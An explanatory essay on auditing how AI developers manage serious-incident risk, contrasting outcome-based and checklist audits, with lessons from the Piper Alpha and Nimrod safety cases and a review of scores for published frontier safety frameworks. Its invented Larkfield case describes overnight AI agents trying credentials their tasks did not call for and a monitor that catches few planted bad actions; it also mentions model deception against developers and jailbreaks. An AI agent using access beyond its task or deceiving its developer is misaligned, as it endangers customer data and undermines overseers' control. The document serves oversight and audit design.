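# Outcome-based auditing of how AI developers manage the risk of serious incidents

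## What an outcome-based audit asks, and how it differs from a checklist audit

An outcome-based audit is an independent examination of whether an organization actually controls a risk, whatever procedure it follows. Here the organization is an AI developer, a company that trains AI models and runs them or sells access to them. The risk is that of a serious incident, an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm or a grave loss of control. The usual alternative is a checklist audit, an independent examination of whether listed documents, procedures and controls are in place. A company can pass one kind of audit and fail the other, even if both are done at the same time.

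Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Developers have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may examine, under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This is starting to change. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to mandate annual third-party audits of the largest developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The auditor is the person or firm that carries out the examination and answers for its conclusions, and what the auditor sets out to establish matters a good deal once audits are compulsory.

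Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent (a system that operates a computer on its own to complete a task) to tidy its patient database, and the agent deletes the records of people in intensive care. That is a serious incident. If a permission setting had blocked the command, the hospital would have had a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The permission setting is a mitigation, a measure meant to make a serious incident less likely or less harmful. The risk that remains after all mitigations are in place is the residual risk. Legislators define "serious" differently. In Illinois, certain kinds of deception by a model against its own developer count as serious incidents even if no one has been harmed.

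### The four questions

In an outcome-based audit, the auditor asks the developer what the most likely causes of a serious incident are, how the developer knows this, what mitigations exist, and whether they work.

A good answer about causes is a short, ranked list of threat models. A threat model describes a path by which a system could come to cause harm, including who or what acts at each step. For example, a criminal opens several accounts, splits a request for malicious software into harmless-looking pieces, and assembles the results at home. A weak answer only names categories such as "misuse" or "loss of control", which don't describe a path that anyone could check a safeguard against. For evidence, the auditor can look at whether staff revised the list when the system changed, and whether engineers outside the risk team name the same paths when asked separately. A near miss that fits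 no path on the list is strong evidence that the list is incomplete.

The auditor asks how the developer knows its ranking is right. In a good answer, the developer traces each judgment to something somebody observed, such as test results, logs, an outsider's experiment or the history of a comparable system, and states what finding would change the order. "Our experts agree" is weak evidence, and so is "it has never happened", at least from a company that has run the system for only a few months. The auditor wants the raw results, not the summary that went to the board, and she wants to compare the near misses that staff reported with the ones she can find in the logs herself. A company with thirty reported near misses may well be in better shape than one with none, because somebody there is looking for them.

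A weak answer about mitigations is typically a long list of measures. In a good answer, the developer ties each measure to the step of the threat model that it interrupts, names the person responsible for it, and says what it fails to stop. The developer also identifies weaknesses that measures share. For example, a filter on a model's outputs and a monitor of its actions may both miss the same attack if engineers built them from the same underlying model. The evidence that measures are in place is in the running system's access lists, configuration files and code, since a policy document shows only what somebody intended.

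Finding out whether the mitigations work takes the most effort. A good answer includes results from trials under conditions close to real use, a count of the failures, and an account of what the developer changed afterwards. One method is the planted failure, a fault or bad action that a tester deliberately introduces to see whether a safeguard catches it. A weak answer cites a vendor's specification or says that nothing has gone wrong since installation. Even a good answer becomes outdated. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the filters and trained refusals on AI models let a measurable share of harmful requests through, and that confidence in them declines as attackers find new techniques. A test result therefore needs a date, the version of the system tested, and some indication of how hard the testers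 tried.

An outcome-based auditor judges evidence about risk rather than counting bad outcomes, because an audit that had to wait for enough catastrophes to count would be of little use. When serious incidents are few, a clean record also proves less than it seems to. Two developers may both have clean records, one because its safeguards stopped eleven of twelve planted attacks and the other because nobody has attacked it yet. Likewise, one incident does not prove that a developer managed risk badly if the developer had identified how it could happen, estimated the residual risk honestly and contained the damage. Some industries have the operator write its answers to questions about risk as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

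### Means, management and results

The contrast between the two audits is based on an older distinction between kinds of rules. In 2003, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished three things a regulator can demand. It can prescribe means, for example by requiring two named employees to approve every access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can require a management process, in which the company must study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and follow the plan. Or it can set a result and let the company choose the method, for example by requiring that a safeguard stop a stated share of attacks in a trial the regulator designs.

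Prescribing the means works when firms resemble each other and the regulator knows which technique is best. Requiring a result works when the regulator can measure it. Coglianese and Lazer saw the best case for requiring a management process where firms differ and results are hard to measure. AI developers fit that description closely, because their methods change within months and the result that matters is the absence of rare events. Illinois has passed a law of this kind. According to Hunton's summary, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate, and responds to incidents. The state does not dictate the thresholds or mitigations.

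The drawback of a management rule is that a company can satisfy it with paperwork. But the kind of rule doesn't dictate the kind of audit. An auditor checking compliance with a management rule can confirm that a framework exists, that it has the required headings and that staff followed it. She can also ask whether following it made a serious incident less likely. The rule's wording often permits either approach, and the choice then depends largely on the auditor's instructions, fee and access. An outcome-based audit takes its criterion, the result, from the third kind of rule, but because nobody can measure the result directly, the auditor has to draw most of the evidence from the company's processes and from tests.

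### One company, two audits

Larkfield, an invented developer, has an incident-response plan, a risk register (a table that gives each risk a score and an owner) that the chief executive signed in March, and a monitoring tool that scans its model's activity for signs of trouble.

The checklist auditor checks whether the plan exists, whether an executive approved it, and whether anyone reviewed it in the past twelve months. He checks that every risk in the register has an owner. He sees the monitoring tool running and confirms that its alerts go to a designated mailbox. He ticks every box within two days, and Larkfield passes.

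His colleague arrives with the four questions. The register lists 41 risks, among them "model misuse" and "loss of control", both scored "medium". When she asks six engineers what worries them, four describe the same problem. Since the spring, agents have been testing software overnight inside Larkfield's cloud account, and the credentials they use also open the customer database. The register has no entry for this, because managers compiled it before the company started using the agents. The scores came from a two-hour workshop at which nobody consulted a log. She reads the logs and finds three nights on which an agent tried a password that its task did not call for. The password had expired each time, and staff had filed all three events as software bugs, so Larkfield had not counted them as near misses.

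She next examines the mitigations and finds that the monitoring tool reads customer traffic, which does not include the overnight runs. The response plan tells the on-call engineer to cut off a misbehaving agent, but the engineer does not have permission to do this. Larkfield's only defense on the most likely path to a serious incident is therefore that the passwords have expired.

The company connects the tool to the overnight runs and asks her to test it again. Over a week she plants 20 bad actions, and the tool flags 12. But staff read the mailbox only in office hours, and only 3 of the 12 flags get a response before the agent would have finished copying the data. Larkfield would have stopped 3 of the 20 actions, or 15 percent. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, but the control would be inadequate across the plausible range.

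The checklist auditor made no error, since every document he ticked was there. Conversely, a rival with no signed register would fail the checklist audit but might do well in the outcome-based one if its engineers kept their threat models on an internal web page, gave agents no standing credentials and planted failures every month.

### What checklists do well

There are good reasons to use a checklist. Two auditors with the same list will usually reach the same result, so an insurer or a government buyer can compare several developers. The audit is cheap, and a company knows in advance what it will have to show and can budget for it. A regulator can also prove in court that a document is missing far more easily than it can prove that a threat model was naive. Finally, checklists catch plain neglect, which is common.

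The verdict on Larkfield, by contrast, depended on one person's skill. She thought to ask the engineers, and she knew how to plant a bad action that resembled a real one. A less able auditor with the same four questions might have tested the tool on customer traffic, where it works, and written a favorable report. Few people have her abilities. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) criticizes the Illinois law for describing a profession that does not exist. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which would be a problem even if there were plenty of auditors.

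Judgment is also easier to bias than a checklist. An auditor who depends on the developer for her next contract can favor it without falsifying anything, by deciding that a threat model is "reasonable" or a catch rate "encouraging". Regulators call it capture when an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), from Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, names further hazards: false confidence, "safety washing" (an audit that serves the developer's reputation more than anyone's safety), and developers who optimize for the audit instead of for safety. The last is surely as great a danger with a published checklist, because the developer has the questions in advance.

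The two approaches can be combined. "Does a monitoring tool exist?" is a poor checklist item. A better one is "How many failures did testers plant this quarter, who chose them, and what share did staff stop in time?", which is about the outcome and nearly as easy to compare across companies. However, items like this go out of date quickly, and somebody with judgment has to keep rewriting them.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels of assurance

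The most detailed proposal for such a profession is the January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors from universities, testing organizations and policy institutes. The co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an assessment of the developers' systems and practices against the relevant standards. Auditors would do both using thorough but protected access to non-public material. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

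They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would have access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. Under this plan, the outcome auditor at Larkfield would have had the right to see the overnight runs.

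The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a developer could do badly in an audit at the highest level. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and his co-authors propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the organization. At AAL-3 they take even fewer assumptions for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper considers neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organizationally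 feasible yet.

A company has the most to gain from slanting its answers to two of the four questions, "How does the developer know?" and "Do they work?" At the levels of assurance now achievable, an auditor still has to take part of those answers on trust.

Brundage and colleagues list the danger that auditing will "devolve into a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges. They recommend that auditors choose their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has preselected. Auditors should also disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit work, and standard terms of engagement should keep companies from shopping for a lenient firm. An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Findings should state their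 assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks for a fast-changing system.

However, under this definition, an auditor who evaluates practices "against relevant standards" depends on the quality of those standards, and the paper counts a company's own stated policies among them. If the policy omits agents that run overnight, a developer can follow it fully and still be exposed to the risks they pose. This gap remains unless auditors use their freedom to set criteria that cover what the policy omits.

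### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team stays at the company, unlike an outside firm that leaves after its visit. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this team from other safety departments because it assesses the company's risk management continuously, reports directly to the board of directors, and is organizationally independent of senior management. Gomez and colleagues develop the idea in practical detail. The team is "internal" mainly because of its reporting line, since a company may hire outsiders for some or all of the work. Internal audit is standard in listed companies and in finance, and it is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which few external assessors get.

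They sort audit work by what the auditors examine, and compare the options by how quickly the assurance goes out of date, what it costs and how much it delays model releases.

| Level of audit | What auditors examine | Decay | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of filters and refusals | High | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response in live operation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
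| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation, power to override | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | Whether failures at one level show up at another | Low | High | Medium |

Of the audits in the table, governance audits are the furthest from the events that hurt people, but they may tempt anyone on a budget because they cost least and stay valid longest. Larkfield had its governance in order but failed in the live system, where auditors can test whether controls work outside the laboratory. When Gomez and her co-authors surveyed the field in December 2025, outside assurance consisted mostly of general security certificates and tests of particular model capabilities. They found little evidence that it covered company-wide controls or compliance with developers' own safety frameworks, the published policies on how they identify, assess and reduce severe risks. It mostly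 did not cover companies' internal use of powerful models before release.

Internal auditors can fill some of that gap, but their ties to colleagues can affect their judgment. Apollo Research warned in 2023 that they may show "anticipatory obedience", or be lenient to avoid a reputation for slowing everyone down. Apollo is an external auditor and so has an interest in the comparison, but these pressures are common in workplaces. External auditors face similar pressure from whoever pays them. An external auditor who can read the internal team's findings and ask the board what it did about them gets some of the benefits of both kinds of audit.

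### Who argues for judging outcomes

Several regulatory proposals come close to the four questions. LawAI describes the most prominent group of them in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Government would define the safety outcomes that developers must achieve, and government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. A nonprofit named Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. The rationale is that legislators and agencies understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them. LawAI worries that developers would be hiring the bodies that certify them.

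Ball makes parts of this case in other writing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than single models or uses, because risk also comes from the software around a model and the computing power behind it. In February 2026, Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the public was relying on "faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well. His June 2026 essay, *What Should Be Done*, gives reasons to favor judgment and reasons to favor checklists. He argues that a safety standard the government produced tomorrow might be irrelevant by September, and that only real-world experience will show "what good looks like". But he also complains that no developer can find out what it must do to win approval for a release, and he wants clear and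 predictable rules, which checklists are good at providing.

Ball now has a stake in the answer because he has joined OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he was to lead a new team whose brief includes the company's internal governance, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his starting date as July 6. The June essay carries a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

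Advocates disagree about who should decide how much safety is enough. Fathom, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, reports that Anthropic would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, set the safety outcomes, while OpenAI would have it set only the audit method. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, favors outcome standards because they define what "safe enough" means as well as how to measure it. The four questions also need a standard for what is enough. A skilled auditor at Larkfield can accurately report that the company would stop 3 out of 20 bad actions, or 18 if that were the result. But somebody else has to decide, before she starts, whether stopping 18 would be enough when an agent can reach every customer's records.

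## Oil platforms and military aircraft: how safety cases fared before AI

British law requires the operator of an oil platform to reduce the risk of a major accident until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the operator must add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The operator must show this in a safety case, which a regulator must accept before the platform may run. Britain introduced this system after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988. The British armed forces also adopted safety cases, including one for an RAF aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

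### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, Occidental Petroleum's oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. The government appointed the Scottish judge Lord Cullen to lead a public inquiry, and ministers published his report on November 12, 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the inquiry confirmed a leak of condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, in the gas compression module. The explosion that followed cut the main power supply and disabled the control room, so the crew lost much of what they needed to contain the fire. Cullen traced the leak to a failure of communication. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump that day and covered the opening with a metal plate, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this.

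The platform had a permit system to prevent this mistake, but workers did not follow it reliably. Government inspectors had visited in June 1988, only weeks earlier. Cullen judged their inspections superficial because they had missed obvious faults. Occidental's senior managers believed that the permit system worked, mainly because nobody had told them otherwise, and they would have had no better evidence to give an auditor.

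More rules would not have solved this, because British safety law had long prescribed particular solutions, usually after accidents, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* says it could not keep pace with new technology. In *The public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster*, an article about his findings, Cullen called for a complete rewrite of the offshore rules so that safety systems could suit each site. He also wanted operators to think through safety themselves, and described the safety case as the means "by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". Of the three kinds of rule, a safety case requirement is closest to one that requires a management process, though the regulator also judges the result.

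The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government accepted all 106 at once (Barrell, 1992). It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, and the new regulations took effect in May 1993. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that operators submitted 214 of the 215 cases on time and the last one a day late. An auditor who checked only for submission would have found almost full compliance, but HSE still had to find out whether the cases were any good.

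### How to build a safety case, and how to challenge one

A safety case consists of claims about safety, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For example, the operator of an oil platform might claim that the risk to its crew from a gas fire is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), then break this claim into smaller ones that somebody can check.

| Claim | Operator's evidence | Assessor's challenge |
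|---|---|---|
| Serious gas leaks are rare | Leak and maintenance records | Does the night shift know which pumps are open? |
| Detectors find a leak quickly | Detector tests | Did anyone test them in the module, in a strong wind? |
| The crew can cut off the gas | Timed valve closures | Do the valves close after an explosion has cut the power? |
| The crew can escape | Timed drills | Has the crew practiced with smoke in the main route? |

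The argument in a safety case needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. Suppose the platform expects one serious leak in ten years and has two ways of cutting off the gas, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 leaks, or once in 100,000 years. But if one leak in 20 causes an explosion that disables both, the crew will lose control of the gas about once in 200 years. The first estimate would then be wrong by a factor of 500 even if every test result was accurate, so an assessor who checked only the test certificates would miss the error.

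Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes a guide for its inspectors called *Safety cases*. Inspectors should expect a safety case to identify its own weaknesses and uncertainties, and the people who will use it to have helped write it. The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which only summarizes the argument and evidence at one point in time, so a company can have a polished report with hardly any argument behind it.

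Offshore, HSE's assessors raised their objections in written notes. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by March 1995 they had sent operators 13 notes of the most serious kind, which operators had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case. Another 575 notes raised issues that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of the notes, almost 45 percent concerned engineering and 40 percent the analysis of hazards and risk. Operators responded by installing or modifying equipment, repeating hazard analyses more rigorously and protecting escape routes better against fire. HSE thought the prospect of such questions might have improved safety as much as the questions themselves, though it could not measure this.

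### Did the offshore regime reduce the risk?

The most direct estimate in the 1995 evaluation covers 13 installations whose operators had calculated the risk of death before and after their planned improvements. Expected deaths fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19. On one platform from 1978, with 155 people on board, the operator put each person's annual risk at 3.9 in 1,000 before the work and 0.83 in 1,000 after it. HSE doubled the number on board to include crew on leave ashore, which gives roughly 1.2 expected deaths a year before the work and 0.26 after.

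However, these figures are predictions by the operators' own staff and contractors. The sample covered about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, and HSE chose installations for which it had enough data. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the improvement. The highest individual risk in the sample, 5.2 in 1,000, was on a small installation that normally has no crew, and the planned work did not reduce it.

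It is also hard to say what caused the improvement. Owners were rebuilding old platforms partly for commercial reasons, and some of the changes had nothing to do with the regulations. University of Aberdeen researchers surveyed 21 companies for HSE. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to the Cullen report. Some companies had acted before the regulations existed because they expected them, so a before-and-after comparison could also understate the effect. The researchers estimated that compliance had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about the paperwork, although most supported the idea of a safety case. Among the workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 percent felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks, but more than a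 fifth thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

Leaks are a second kind of evidence, since a large escape of oil or gas is a near miss for another Piper Alpha. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* gives 61 major or significant releases in 2008/09, the lowest number since HSE began regulating the industry, then 85 and 73 in the next two years. HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) lists 27 significant releases in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with no major releases in either year. The 2025 count is about three quarters lower than the 2010/11 count.

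Some of this fall must be due to the decline of North Sea production, because closed platforms cannot leak. Reporting rules also changed in 2014 and 2015, and the drop from 27 to 19 could easily be chance. The release records listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* begin in 1992, so there is no comparable series from before the regulations. Progress was also uneven. HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging "on an unprecedented level," says UK HSE* reports that HSE warned the industry in 2018 that safety standards were stagnating. The absence of another offshore fire on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988 is weak evidence that the regime worked, because Britain had none before 1988 either. The regime probably did help, judging by the hundreds of objections that HSE raised and the physical changes that followed, but nobody has isolated its effect.

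### Nimrod XV230

The first Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft to enter RAF service was XV230, in 1969. On September 2, 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* contains the review's executive summary.

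He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling and reached a duct carrying hot air from the engines. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) puts the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. Engineers had installed the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refueling equipment in about 1989, and each change contributed to the danger. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

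The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

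The fatal hazard was on the list, as number H73. BAE had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant nobody had properly assessed it. Forty percent of the hazards were open and 30 percent unclassified. BAE's representatives deliberately did not disclose this when they handed over the work in 2004, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this near miss should have served as a warning.

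The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and this assumption turned the safety case into a formality. They did not consult the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, few of whom even knew that the case existed. The case also did not address the missing fire suppression. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and thought it worse than useless because it gave people false confidence.

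Haddon-Cave found faults like Nimrod's in military safety cases generally, which suggests that the problem went beyond people doing their jobs badly on one aircraft. The safety cases were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Cullen had heard much the same when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

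An outcome-based duty can decay in this way because operators can commission, pay for and sign a document more easily than they can deliver safety by a given date. Once the operator and auditor both treat the document as the duty, the audit becomes a checklist audit, even though the law still requires an outcome.

### What the inquiries recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The armed forces would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short case and one risk register, under an independent airworthiness authority. He also endorsed a proposal by John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that the case should argue that risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe, and should say where more work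 is needed. Cullen wanted the operator and regulator to keep discussing the case and never treat it as finished.

A company can write its safety case in-house and still have it audited independently. People who work with the system daily should write the case, and someone with no stake in the answer should challenge it. For the Nimrod, a contractor wrote most of the case and the independent adviser did not challenge it. Offshore, HSE had its own specialists and could refuse a case, which is probably the most important difference between the two regimes.

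Even after the recommendations, the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the safety claim. Its manual also keeps the name "safety case" and still defines it as a case that a system "is safe".

### What is harder with AI

AI developers now write similar documents, including Anthropic's risk reports, but they have less time to complete them. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years when work on its safety case began, and an analysis that took four years could still have been useful when it was finished. An AI developer that took four years would be describing a model it had replaced long before.

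The physics of both accidents was also well understood. An engineer who noticed fuel pipes next to a hot duct could show the danger without waiting for a fire. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's weights what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, so assessors depend much more on tests.

HSE has more than three decades of records on leaks from offshore equipment, which changes slowly. Even so, Pape (1992), then HSE's head of offshore safety analysis, discussed the uncertainties in calculating risk from such data in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*. For advanced AI, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues note in *Public vs Private Bodies* that the costs to third parties are difficult to estimate reliably. Developers of AI agents have only a few years of incidents to draw on, and many of those involved models no longer in use.

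## Scoring the safety frameworks that AI developers publish

Most outsiders cannot read an AI developer's logs or plant failures in its systems, but they can read its safety framework. Unlike a safety case, a framework consists largely of conditional promises, because the developer writes it before knowing what its next models can do. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2025 that once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, the company would guard it more strictly against misuse and theft.

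At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve companies that had kept the promise. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and it applies the checklist method carefully. The team scored every company on the same 65 criteria and published a reason for each of the 780 marks, so readers who disagree with a mark can see why it was given.

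### Risk tolerance and two kinds of indicator

The criteria follow *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI had published in February 2025 and which draws on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally this is a number, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, per year or other unit of time. If nobody can quantify the severity, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example to a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules are far stricter, requiring catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues think that regulators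 should in principle set the tolerance for AI, and that developers should publish their own until regulators do.

A developer cannot measure this risk directly before it releases a model, so it uses two proxies. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by the share of a set of hacking tasks that the model completes. A key control indicator measures the strength of the mitigations, for example by the share of attacks that a safeguard stops. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. Once the model reaches the risk threshold, the mitigations must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can.

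Suppose a developer will accept a 1 percent chance per year that criminals use its model to black out a city. Its experts estimate that, without safeguards, a model that completes 60 percent of the hacking tasks would create a 10 percent chance per year. If the risk falls in proportion to the attempts blocked, the safeguards must stop 90 percent of attempts. For a more capable model, with a 20 percent risk without safeguards, they must stop 95 percent. Any two of the three quantities (the accepted risk, the risk without safeguards and the share of attempts blocked) determine the third. A developer whose best safeguard stops 90 percent of attempts can therefore release only the weaker model, unless it is willing to accept a 2 percent risk.

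A risk model, which is a threat model with an estimate for each step, connects these numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to find out which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A mistake in the risk model can make the thresholds worthless. In the blackout example, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts against a safeguard that stops 90 percent of them has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once. If attackers can try again, most of the original risk remains even though the safeguard meets its threshold in every test.

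### What earns a point

SaferAI divided its criteria into four parts (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance), each worth a quarter of the total. Within each part, it weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on a criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three parts, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

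The table gives three criteria and Anthropic's results on each. The points in brackets are the most each criterion can add to a total score out of 100 under SaferAI's weights.

| Criterion | What full marks require | What Anthropic's policy contained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the developer retests its models (1.25 points) | Regular retests that draw out a model's full abilities, at intervals that depend on both time and computing power, with clear reasons for the interval | A full retest after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements made since training | 100% |
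| External auditors (2.5 points) | Reviews of risks, controls and adherence to the framework by outside experts or an audit firm, ideally fully independent and with sufficient access | A roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, and advice from outside experts on its assessments | 75% |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient (1.75 points) | Evidence in advance that the planned measures will meet their target, such as experiments showing 99.9 percent resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), a standard of proof chosen beforehand, and little room for discretion | A plan for testers to attack the safeguards, but no evidence in advance that the safeguards would be good enough | 25% |

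Anthropic got full marks for the first criterion even though it had earlier lengthened the interval from three months to six. The scorers do not explain why six months would be short enough. For the second criterion, Anthropic limited the yearly review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it earned most of its 75 percent by promising to check that procedures were followed. The scorers named this as a limitation. But they gave the highest mark on the criterion, 90 percent, to the Emirati firm G42, which also promised yearly audits of compliance.

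The third criterion comes closest to the auditor's question of whether the measures work, and no company scored above 25 percent on it. The study has similar criteria for security measures and for measures against loss of control. These three criteria are together worth 5 points out of 100, compared with 25 for governance.

### The scores and the 54 percent ceiling

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also added up the best mark any company earned on each criterion. They found that a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median.

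| Part of the framework | Best company | Median | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal audit from banks or from each other. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, the combined best practices earn only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. Nine companies scored zero for looking for risks that nobody has identified, and the other three scored 10 percent or less. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

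Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If the scorers had marked Anthropic one step lower on external auditors and on oversight from outside the board, OpenAI would have come first. The reviewers worked from existing marks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent markings. The 54 percent is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve marks each time favors marks that were too generous. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on what a scorecard counts. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of a company's safety work, gives Google DeepMind the same 20 percent but Meta only 5 percent.

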